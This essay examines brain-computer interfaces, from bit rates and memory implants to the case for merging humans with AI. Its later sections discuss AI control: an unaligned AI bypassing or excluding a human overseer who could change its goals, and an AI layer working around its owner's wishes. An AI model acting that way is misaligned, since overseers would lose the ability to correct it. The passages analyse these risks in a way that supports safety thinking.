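Predictive software can reduce the number of choices a user has to make, but if the signal is too weak, the software starts to add content the user didn't choose. Conversation at 150 words a minute carries about 12.5 bits a second after allowing for how predictable English is. According to Paradromics, electrodes inside a blood vessel provide less than 1 bit a second. A language model could turn that signal into 150 fluent words a minute, but it would have to invent most of the content. The arithmetic supports this argument, although Paradromics has an interest in making it because the company makes the high-resolution alternative.

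### Would a telephone do as well?

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a high-bandwidth link that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said, because they are too slow. Fingers are indeed slow, but people can communicate faster without surgery. Switching from typing on a phone to talking to it raises a person's output from about 3 bits a second to 13.

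Zheng and Meister call the hope of going much faster "the Musk illusion". They suggest that because a person could have any one of about a thousand (2¹⁰) thoughts in a given second, it feels as if they could have them all at once, when in practice the thoughts come one after another. Based on their survey of human performance, they predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he used, so a telephone would be enough.

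Zheng and Meister's advice to use a telephone applies to people who can speak, including most people with paralysis. Someone who can't move their arms could ask a robot for a drink in two or three words, and the robot could work out the movements. A telephone wouldn't help T15, whose implant lets him communicate about nine times faster.

Results so far fit the prediction, since the fastest cursor users reach about 10 bits a second and the fastest speech users about 6. But most of these systems decode attempted movements, so they can't go faster than the person can attempt them. Their speeds would be the same whether thought ran at 10 bits a second or 1,000.

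This is also the best reply to Zheng and Meister, because their survey covers only what people did with their bodies and so can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang doubts that any such stream is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, but treats its speed as an open question.

### An experiment that could decide it

To test whether people can think faster than their bodies can express, researchers would have to decode choices that a person never tries to act on, in a task with known right answers. They could recruit people who can speak normally and already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, such as epilepsy treatment. A screen would show pairs of random digits, and the volunteers would add each pair and think of the last digit of the sum without moving. If all ten answers were equally likely, each would carry 3.3 bits, so three correct answers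 a second would amount to 10 bits a second.

Random digits would keep a language model from predicting the answers. The decoder might still read the digits from the visual cortex and add them itself. To rule this out, the researchers could sometimes ask volunteers to subtract instead, without giving the decoder this information. If the decoder was reading the volunteers' answers, its output would switch from sums to differences.

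The researchers would then present the digits faster and faster until the rate of correct answers stopped rising, and compare this rate with the same people's rate when speaking or pressing keys. They would also need to confirm that the volunteers recognised the decoded answers as their own. Asking them to check every answer would slow them down, but the researchers could replay a random sample afterwards with a few answers changed, and see whether the volunteers noticed.

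If volunteers produced and recognised answers at 100 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's limit would be wrong. If the rate stayed near 10 while more electrodes made the decoder almost perfect, the thinking itself would have to be slow, at least for this kind of task. A low rate with a poor decoder would prove little, because the electrodes might be in the wrong place. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (Aleph, 2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain.

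### Merge Labs

Several companies hope to record from much more of the brain without putting electrodes into it. One of them, Merge Labs, launched in January 2026 with $250 million in seed funding (Bowden, 2026, *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*). Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it invested because technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express intent. It expects brain-computer interfaces to give anyone a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI.

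Merge plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. Ultrasound can already detect brain activity indirectly, by mapping blood flow. The sound waves scatter off red blood cells, and more blood flows to neurons when they fire, so the map shows roughly which areas are active. Aleph, a separate company, says physics allows such a map to have a million independent points, each less than a millimetre across. Two of Merge's founders, Mikhail Shapiro and Sumner Norman, were on a team that used ultrasound in 2021 to predict which way monkeys were about to move.

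That team worked through an opening in the skull, because bone weakens and distorts ultrasound. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed image of blood vessels taken through an intact human skull, but the image does not show thoughts. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026).

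Blood flow also changes slowly, over seconds, while T15's decoder makes a new estimate every 80 milliseconds. Measuring it at a million points would greatly widen the top of Jiang's funnel, but would still be too slow to track individual speech sounds. Molecules that respond directly to neurons could in principle avoid this delay, but they would have to reach the right cells safely.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't report a bit rate, decoded words or cursor movements from Merge's method. OpenAI says AI will help by interpreting intent from "limited and noisy signals". But the more limited the signals are, the more the AI will have to guess what the user means, and the more of its guesses the user will have to check.

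## Brain implants that write information in

Even if people could tell an AI system what they want very quickly, they would still have to absorb its replies. An implant could help with that only by putting information into the brain. Some paralysed people with implants can already feel touches that a computer creates, and in a few trials, stimulation has helped patients remember pictures they had just seen. Producing a sensation, strengthening a memory and loading new knowledge are very different tasks, and nobody has reported giving a person a fact or a skill they had never learned. Enthusiasts still often treat today's implants as early versions of a machine for downloading knowledge.

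### Touch and sight

Jiang cites a 2021 experiment with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When the robot's fingers pressed on something, other electrodes delivered small pulses of current to the brain area that handles touch, and he felt the pressure in his own palm and fingers. With this artificial touch, his typical time to pick up an object and place it on a platform fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. Most of the gain came from grasping, which took 4.6 seconds instead of 13.3. He had practised the tasks for about two years, mostly without the sensation, but he improved as soon as it became reliable.

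Only one person took part, and the stimulation conveyed little more than how hard two of the robot's fingers were pressing. But he couldn't easily judge that pressure by sight, and the information arrived in a form his brain could already use.

Richer sensations are harder to create. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025) let three paralysed men design their own. Each man adjusted the stimulation until it felt like stroking a cat or touching an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key. The researchers later replayed the sensations without showing pictures of the objects and asked which object each one matched. Two of the men were right 36 and 37 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and the third did no better than chance. When the researchers retested some of the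 sensations several weeks later, all three men were at chance.

Identifying one of five objects perfectly would convey log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. At 37 percent accuracy, a touch may convey as little as 0.1 bits, although the true figure was probably higher because the men tended to confuse similar objects, such as the cat and the towel. The men could easily have designed five sensations that simply differed from one another, for example by making some much stronger, but they would then have had to learn what each one meant, as people learn Braille. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Training‐Free Regulation of Grasping by Intracortical Tactile Feedback Designed via S1‐M1 Communication* that artificial touch is mostly counterintuitive and usually takes training.

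Artificial sight is even cruder. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports on the third blind patient to receive an implant developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology, with 544 electrodes in the visual cortex. Its developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander, and say it won't let people read or recognise faces. If every electrode produced one separate dot, the picture would be about 23 by 23 dots. For the implant to deliver the million bits a second that Vinge hoped for, each electrode would have to carry over 1,800 bits a second, about 18 times the maximum for an optic nerve fibre.

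Neuralink is developing a similar device called Blindsight. Musk described it as ready and waiting for regulators (Loupia, 2026, *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*). As of 3 December, no human had yet received the implant (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

An eye implant called PRIMA has done better. Surgeons place the chip under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration, and special glasses project infrared images onto it. Frank Holz and colleagues implanted it in 38 people and assessed 32 of them, according to HealthDay's *AAO PRIMA implant and glasses improve visual acuity in geographic atrophy* (2025). After a year, 81 percent could see meaningfully better, and 84 percent said they used the device to read at home, as Retinal Physician's *PRIMA implant shows clinical potential*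 reports. Their average acuity was still only about 20/400, which means they had to be 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight could make out at 400 feet. Half of the 38 had surgical complications. The trial had no comparison group, but European regulators have since cleared the device for sale, according to Landymore's *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (2026).

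PRIMA probably works as well as it does because the surviving retinal cells and the optic nerve still transmit its signals in roughly the usual way. It can let people read again, but they still have to read each page as anyone else would.

### Strengthening a memory

Other researchers stimulate the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps form new memories. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes a trial by Robert Hampson and colleagues with eight epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image, waited while the screen went blank, and tried to pick the image out of four or five.

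The researchers recorded each patient's hippocampus during this task and built a mathematical model from the trials that the patient got right. The model predicted how neurons in one part of the hippocampus should fire, given the activity in the part that feeds into it. The researchers then stimulated the hippocampus with the predicted pattern during new trials, and scores rose by 37 percent over the patients' baseline. In a harder test, with photographs and delays of up to 75 minutes, scores rose by 35 percent. At that rate, someone who would normally remember 20 pictures would remember 27.

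The current alone doesn't explain the gain, because random stimulation left patients' scores the same or made them worse. But eight patients is a very small sample. According to the 2026 review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, researchers still have to establish whether the effect holds in larger groups, and stimulating the hippocampus without following its activity often impairs memory.

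The patients had to look at every picture they remembered. Hampson described the stimulation as a boost to memory, "not as a replacement". The same group later tried something closer to writing in content. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) used each patient's own brain activity to work out a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five categories (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). Fourteen patients then looked at pictures while receiving the matching pattern, a pattern for a different category, or no stimulation. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, they rated how familiar the pictures looked.

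Roeder and colleagues could compare 67 combinations of patient and category. The matching pattern significantly improved memory in nine of them and worsened it in five, while the wrong pattern improved it in seven and worsened it in nine. If the patterns had carried the idea of an animal or a building, the wrong ones should have helped much less often than the matching ones. A typical patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with the matching pattern, so the trial could easily have missed real effects, and some of the apparent ones may be due to chance.

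Nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. None of the four patients with normal memory who received the same stimulation improved in any category with the matching pattern. The trial therefore gives no reason to expect much benefit for healthy people who want to keep up with an AI system.

Even a memory implant that worked perfectly in healthy people would have a limited effect on assimilation, because they would still take in each page at their usual speed. If a reader normally remembers 40 percent of what they read, a 35 percent improvement would raise that to 54 percent. Forgetting nothing would raise it to 100 percent, or two and a half times the original amount.

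### Loading something new into an animal

Animal experiments have come closer to loading new knowledge. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes rats that received stimulation patterns derived from the brains of other rats. The patterns helped the recipients retain information over delays they had not encountered before. The recipients were doing the task themselves, so the experiment shows that a pattern from one brain can strengthen memory in another, but not that it can replace the experience of doing the task.

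In *Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience* (2019), Gisella Vetere and colleagues replaced experience with direct stimulation. They used light to activate the nerve endings in mice that normally respond to a particular smell, and at the same time activated pathways that signal either reward or danger. The mice later sought out or avoided the real smell, although they had never encountered it. In *Inception of Memories That Guide Vocal Learning in the Songbird* (2019), Wenchan Zhao and colleagues activated a pathway in the brains of young zebra finches. Longer pulses led the birds to sing longer notes as they grew up, much as if they had heard an adult sing that way.

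These results show that a memory can be implanted in an animal, but the amount of information was tiny. Whether a given smell is good or bad is one bit, and the length of a note is a few bits. The researchers also relied on machinery that the animals already had, and a mouse has no such machinery for a theorem. The mice were born with a detector for that smell and with circuits for approaching and avoiding things. Finches have a period in which they learn songs from adults, and the finches in the experiment still had to practise singing.

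### Why a faster connection would not be enough

A high-definition screen with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each described by 24 bits and refreshed 60 times a second, receives about 3 gigabits a second. Someone reading text on it at an ordinary pace takes in about 20 bits a second. People therefore already own devices that can deliver data over a hundred million times faster than they can read.

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom argued against implants on the grounds that the eye already comes with a large amount of brain tissue well adapted to finding meaning in what it receives. Pumping more data into the brain would not make a person learn much faster unless the parts that make sense of the data also improved, and those make up most of the brain. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It,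 Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that to beat reading, an implant would have to connect new material with a person's thoughts, unspoken beliefs and existing skills.

To do that, engineers would need to know the format in which a particular brain stores what it knows. A very small artificial network shows why this is difficult. Suppose that two networks, A and B, have each learned to work out the price of some fruit:

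cost = 3 × apples + 5 × pears

In A, unit 1 multiplies the number of apples by 3 and unit 2 multiplies the number of pears by 5. B happened to learn the reverse arrangement, with pears in unit 1 and apples in unit 2. Both always give the right price. Then the price of a pear rises to 6, and A learns this by changing the number in its unit 2 from 5 to 6. The same change would also give an exact copy of A the right price. But if B sets the number in its own unit 2 to 6, it will charge 6 for apples and still charge 5 for pears.

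B could learn the correct price from the sentence "pears now cost 6", provided it understood the sentence and could work out which of its own numbers to change. People have to teach each other this way. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that AI systems have a great advantage over people in sharing what they learn. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model on different data and average the changes each copy makes to its connection strengths, or weights. Every copy then benefits from what the others learned. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange a trillion numbers at a time, while a sentence of 100 characters carries about 100 bits.

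The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since most of those trillion numbers will change very little. But Hinton's main point doesn't depend on the exact amounts. Copying weights works because each weight does the same job in every copy, but no two brains have the same connections. As Bostrom put it, each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, depending on its experiences, genes and chance.

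This also helps explain why artificial touch works. The brain's touch area is a rough map of the body, with the same general plan in everyone, so surgeons know roughly where to find the fingers. No one has a comparable map for abstract knowledge such as number theory.

An implant could in theory translate ideas between brains by reading the activity for an idea in one brain and producing the equivalent activity in another. Bostrom thought building the translator would probably be as hard as building an AI with human-level intelligence. That objection is weaker now that AI systems are so capable. But even a very intelligent translator would need to record and stimulate perhaps billions of separate neurons, and would need data about what their activity means in each person. *If Anyone Builds It* says scientists are still far from knowing the brain's "data format", and that partial discoveries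 about the format might help AI researchers before they helped anyone build an implant.

### What monkeys could learn in a day

If an implant delivered signals in an unfamiliar form, the brain might do some of the translating itself by learning to use them. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) found in *Neural constraints on learning* that how hard this kind of learning is depends on what the brain already does.

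Two monkeys moved a cursor on a screen by changing the activity of neurons in their motor cortex, which the researchers recorded through 85 to 91 channels. Neurons that share inputs tend to fire faster or slower together rather than independently, so some combinations of activity hardly ever occur. About ten patterns of joint activity described most of what the neurons did. The researchers called the set of activity that these patterns can produce the intrinsic manifold.

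Each day the monkeys began with a mapping from brain activity to cursor movement that felt natural to them. The researchers then changed the mapping. In some sessions, the monkeys could keep using their usual patterns of activity but had to use them differently, so that a pattern that had moved the cursor left might now move it up. In other sessions, they could control the cursor well only by producing patterns outside the manifold. In an account by NICHD, a US health research institute, Sadtler compared the task to using a computer mouse turned upside down, except that the mouse is inside the brain.

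Both kinds of change disrupted the monkeys' control about equally at first. Within hours, the monkeys generally regained good control if their usual patterns were enough, but improved little or not at all if they needed new ones. When the researchers restored the original mapping, the monkeys were briefly clumsy with it after the first kind of change but not after the second. The clumsiness suggests that they had learned something they now had to undo.

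Emily Oby and colleagues, in *New Neural Activity Patterns Emerge with Long-Term Learning* (2019), found that monkeys could overcome this obstacle and produce new patterns of neural activity after several days of practice. The order of the patterns may be harder to change. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) reports that even after extended practice, monkeys could not reverse their natural sequences of neural activity or otherwise depart from them.

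These experiments tested how monkeys control their own neurons, not how the neurons respond to stimulation, so they bear only indirectly on loading a skill. An implant could force neurons into a pattern that the animal could not produce unaided. But once the stimulation stopped, the unchanged connections would tend to produce the same patterns as before. To give someone a lasting skill, the device would have to change the connections without spoiling the other skills that depend on them. This would presumably be easiest when the new skill only required using existing patterns in a new way. An implant that taught the viola might help a violinist a lot, but someone who had never played an instrument would need much more rewiring.

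### Piano playing and proofs

Some skills also depend on the rest of the body. Jiang considers copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The activity would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and hearing, and the way their brain corrects mistakes. A command that stretches the thumb and little finger across an octave in a large hand would miss the key in a small one. Riding a bicycle also takes constant small corrections based on sight, balance and how that particular bicycle moves. Jiang therefore describes such a skill as coordination between brain, body and surroundings that has to develop through trial and error.

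This is a strong argument against acquiring skills instantly, but not against learning them faster. Jiang thinks implants might speed up practice by giving richer feedback, correcting errors sooner and encouraging useful changes in the brain. How much time this could save is unknown.

Jiang explicitly leaves open whether an implant could write in facts and abstract concepts. The argument from the body doesn't apply to a proof, which doesn't depend on physical traits such as finger length. But, as Hirsch argued about looking things up, a fact is of little use to someone who lacks the background to understand it. If an implant gave such a person the sentence "every nontrivial zero lies on the critical line", they could recite the Riemann Hypothesis without knowing what it meant. To understand it, they would need the concepts of a complex number, a function and a zero, each with its own links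 to examples and methods.

An implanted belief would also be hard to check. People can usually ask where they read something and whether the source was reliable, but if a fact appeared among their memories, they might have no reason to doubt it. In Verbaarschot and colleagues' experiment, two of the three men were almost certain which object they were feeling, whether they were right or wrong.

If only a superintelligence had ever had an idea, there would be no human brain to copy it from. The machine would have to work out which of a person's existing concepts the idea could build on, which concepts were missing, and in what order to add them, as a good teacher does. The person's brain would still have to change at each step, and nobody knows whether it could safely change much faster than it does when people study.

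## The argument for integration as a way to keep up

People who argue for integration expect AI systems to become so capable that humans will lose control of them unless humans and AI are closely joined. No one can learn a theorem through today's implants, so the argument depends on later ones. It could fail even if engineers solved every technical problem, because it also depends on how fast AI improves, what goals the AI has, and whether anyone would keep the human involved.

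### The case for joining with machines

Set out in steps, the case is:

1. AI systems will far outrun people who have only their own brains, screens and keyboards.
2. People who can't follow what those systems are doing can't steer them.
3. Closer coupling lets people follow more of it.
4. So closer coupling preserves human control.

In the manifesto *Phase Lock*, published in October, Pugnet (2026) calls the mismatch behind the first two steps "the bandwidth problem". AI is becoming more capable, but people's ability to direct, understand and govern it doesn't keep up. Pugnet describes two ways to align AI, or get it to pursue what people want. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside, and Pugnet expects it to work for a few more years. "Alignment-by-integration" couples human values and intentions directly to the machine. Pugnet thinks only integration can last, and that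 people would have to set the terms before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

In a passage of Urban's 2017 essay quoted in niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, Musk imagines that such a link would make AI "a tertiary layer that feels like it's part of you". The two existing layers are the limbic system, which is involved in hunger and fear, and the cortex, which people use to plan. Someone who wants both to work and to put it off feels like one person struggling with themselves. Urban expects that a disagreement with the AI layer would feel the same, and that when the layer solved a problem, the person would think "Aha! I got it."

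Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge" is more about avoiding conflict. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him as saying that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and objects that friendship isn't really a merge. The alternative to merging was for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a phrase that Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also picks out. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. By 2025 Altman was writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar.

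The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then head of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, called for a "crash program" to develop brain technology so that people could keep up with AI. The science writer John Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* that researchers were nowhere near achieving this. Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that people will go beyond the limits of their biological brains, became an adviser to the brain-interface company Subsense in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil told the company's guests that smartphones slow people's access to AI.

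### How fast the machines are improving

The best-known measurements of AI's pace come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then fits a curve for each AI model that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

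P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, and β is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. If β is 1, a model has an 80 percent chance at a task a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20 percent chance at one four times as long.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

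Task length is only a rough proxy for ability. Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and one leading model could make coffee in a real kitchen only if the job took about two minutes (METR, 2026). A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

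The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those seen at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would delay the point when AI outpaces people at everyday research by much longer than a constant gap would. A constant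 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace.

None of this shows that unaided humans can keep up indefinitely. Machines already produce results in mathematics faster than specialists can read them, and the first premise requires only that the same eventually happen in other fields.

### Steering what nobody can follow

People often steer things they don't understand, which counts against the second premise. Airline passengers, for example, choose where to go without knowing how to fly. Picking one of a thousand destinations takes 10 bits, which a person can supply in about a second, so giving directions doesn't require a fast link.

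Passengers can rely on a pilot because other people can follow what pilots do. Examiners have tested the pilot, engineers have inspected the plane, and investigators will study the wreckage if it crashes. The pilot also shares the passengers' risk. With a superintelligence, there might be nobody able to test it as an examiner tests a pilot. People would then need either a mechanical check, such as Lean for proofs, or good reason to believe that the machine's goals matched their own. The premise is therefore true only of work that nobody can check, done by a machine that nobody has reason to trust. That may be a large part of what a superintelligence does.

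The third premise is plausible for small gains. Implants already help people who can't speak or type, and a healthy person might benefit from better attention or memory. A larger gain would require increasing the bandwidth of the mind itself, as well as that of its connection to the machine. Pugnet hopes that brain-computer interfaces will do this, but nobody has shown how. Even if an implant let its owner follow ten times as much of an AI system's work, the gain would have to arrive early enough and last long enough to matter.

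### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, address the question of timing with an analogy on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but that nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908, when the Model T went on sale, even with a twenty-year head start. They conclude that by the time people can build a horse that fast, cars that fast will have existed for a long time.

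An analogy can't prove which technology will come first. In 1993 Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be the easier route. In the 33 years since, AI systems have gone from barely following a sentence to finding a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance, while the best speech implants are still slower than ordinary conversation. One likely reason is that engineers can change an AI model and test it again the same week, whereas researchers who work on the brain have no documentation for it and can't run experiments that might kill the person.

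Integration may arrive long after the AI it is meant to keep up with. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Subsense is still experimenting on mice. It plans to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, but the cap it displayed in September was a non-working mock-up.

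Such forecasts can change quickly. In August, the most bullish of these forecasters gave the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. But a delay of two or three years wouldn't give Subsense enough time to get from mouse studies to a consumer product that makes healthy people much better at thinking.

AI might speed up the work on implants. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the hope that AI systems somewhat below human level will accelerate science enough for enhanced, human-like minds to come first. A commenter on the post thinks good implants are unlikely to arrive before AI matches people at most things, and says most people who study the question agree. AI also speeds up AI research, and probably helps more there. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was already making progress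 about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Implant research also requires observing patients over time, which AI can't speed up. T15's long-term results, for example, appeared three years after his operation.

### How long a fixed gain would last

Even an implant that arrived tomorrow might not help for long. The blogger niplav argues that interfaces offer people an advantage "by a constant factor". If an implant makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI system, the advantage is gone once the system is twice as capable. With METR's doubling time, a gain of g would last

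3.6 × log₂ g months

| Gain from the implant | AI doubles every 3.6 months | AI doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 5.8 years |

The right-hand column uses the slow end of the trend METR found for earlier years. Speech implants suggest how large a realistic gain might be. Their best rate, counting only correct words, rose by about half between 2023 and October 2026. AI progress offsets a gain of that size in two months.

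These figures are based on the assumption that a task twice as long is twice as hard to supervise, but nobody knows how difficulty actually grows with length. It could grow faster than length, since METR's researcher notes that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. It could also grow more slowly, if longer tasks came with clearer reports. But as long as AI improves by a steady percentage, people will have to multiply their own abilities again each year to keep up, whatever the multiplier turns out to be.

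Even if implants keep improving, as an advocate could argue, they would need to help ten times as much every year to keep up with the pace METR reports. No technology that involves surgery has improved at anything like that rate.

A better reply is that the machine half of the partnership improves by itself. Someone connected to this year's model could connect to next year's without another operation, so the pair would gain from every advance in AI. That is true, but the human half stays the same. By Amdahl's law, the part of the work that waits for a person soon limits the speed of the whole. If Anyone Builds It asks what use it would be to control ten computers with one's mind if an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster. If the pair stopped waiting for the person, it would keep up easily, but only because the machine was doing nearly everything.

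### Why would anyone keep the human part?

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that merging would be pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would hardly count. The result would be almost the same as a pure AI. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, describes his view and adds that Kurzweil made the same point in 2001. Kurzweil, one of the best-known advocates of merging, supported connecting brains to computers but thought it would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades.

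Competition could push humans out of decisions well before their input stopped being useful. Suppose two companies use the same AI system to carry out a plan that requires 10,000 decisions, each of which depends on the one before. At the first company, a director with a perfect implant approves each decision in one second, so the plan takes nearly three hours. The second company lets the AI make each decision alone in a thousandth of a second, and finishes in ten seconds. The first company can still win if the director's judgement is good enough to be worth the wait, as human judgement was in freestyle chess for a few years until the programs improved.

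A 2017 article in The Conversation raised this objection within days of Musk's proposal. It argued that people might be useful at first for filling gaps, such as decisions that depend heavily on context, but that there would be less and less reason to include them as the technology improved. niplav expects translation to add further delay, because an AI system's concepts may become so alien that they need converting into human ones before a person can contribute.

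There are good reasons to keep a slower partner anyway. Countries require a doctor to sign certain prescriptions and a judge to pass sentence, even if a machine would be quicker, because they want someone to be responsible. Governments could likewise require AI systems to wait for a human who is coupled to them. But a company or country that secretly dropped the human would gain an advantage, so the rule would have to apply almost everywhere. And if governments could enforce that rule, they could also keep people without implants in charge by requiring AI systems to wait for them, though those people would take longer.

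People may also feel pressure to keep up with one another. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. This pressure might lead many people to buy implants, but it gives an AI company no reason to slow its system down to their speed. It also conflicts with Altman's hope for one team, since people who compete through their implants could remain as divided as they are now.

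### Would coupling align the machine?

Even if speed didn't matter, niplav argues, living permanently connected to a superintelligence would be safe only if the AI was already aligned. A person who can overrule an AI system or change its goals is an obstacle to almost anything else it might be trying to do, so an unaligned system would have a reason to bypass or exclude them. An aligned system would respect the person's wishes whether they came through electrodes or by telephone. Any link that can write to the brain also gives whoever controls the other end a new way to influence the person.

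Musk's three layers suggest that a digital layer might work for the cortex as the cortex works for the limbic system. The cortex is far more capable than the limbic system, yet people use much of their intelligence to get the food and comfort that older parts of the brain make them want.

niplav calls the comparison "leaky". The cortex and the limbic system evolved in the same body and neither can outlive the other, but an AI system could keep running without its human. People also don't always obey their appetites, and have invented diets and contraception to get around them. If a digital layer treated its owner's wishes the way people treat their appetites, it would satisfy some, manage others and find ways around the rest.

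*Alignment as Neural Integration*, an essay that favours this approach, acknowledges that a connection alone isn't enough. The brain has a network of regions that detects when a line of reasoning conflicts with the body's needs. A chat window has no such check, so the reader can miss a fluent mistake, and one side can dominate without anyone noticing a conflict. The essay therefore calls for a link that keeps a lasting record of the person's values and earlier positions and compares the AI's output with it. That would be useful, but whatever did the comparing would need to understand both the person's values and the superintelligence's plans, and people would have to be sure that it was aligned too.

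A more promising part of Pugnet's case is that brain-computer interfaces could supply training data as well as widen the connection. AI systems could then learn what people value directly from brain recordings instead of guessing from what they write and click. For example, a guest who politely praises a terrible meal would no longer mislead the system. The 2021 post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* likewise separates using implants to help align AI from using them to enhance people or merge them with machines.

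Brain data would still need to be interpreted, though. niplav doubts that the brain holds final goals in a form distinguishable from plans and habits. A recording from a smoker trying to quit might show both a strong craving and a sincere wish to be rid of it. An AI system that detected both would still have to work out which to act on, and the smoker may not be sure either.

This use of implants is worth studying, but it doesn't support the argument for integration as a way to keep up. A few hundred volunteers might provide the data, and no one else would need surgery. The training would have to happen before the AI became too powerful to correct. If it worked, people would have an aligned machine that they could direct without following most of what it did.

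Other proposals give the human a definite job. An AI system might handle only short-term plans, for example, and leave the long-term ones to a person with an implant. This would give the person real control, but the system would have to wait for them. Or a supervisor might watch the system's reasoning as it happened and step in when it went wrong, which would work as long as the reasoning was slow and familiar enough for a person to follow. Both proposals are more specific than most talk of merging. niplav looked for a clear public explanation of how a merge would make AI go well, could not find one, and worried that "a complete company has been built" on the idea.

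### Who has assimilated whom?

Now suppose that the partnership somehow succeeds. It keeps up with the best AI systems, nobody removes the human, and the machine means well. Imagine that person and machine begin by doing equal amounts of thinking, and that the machine's amount then doubles every 3.6 months while the person's stays the same. After t months the person's share is

1 / (1 + 2^(t/3.6))

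This comes to 9 percent after one year, 1 percent after two and 0.1 percent after three. The doubling time is for task length rather than thought, so the exact dates mean little, but the percentage would keep falling with any steady growth on only one side.

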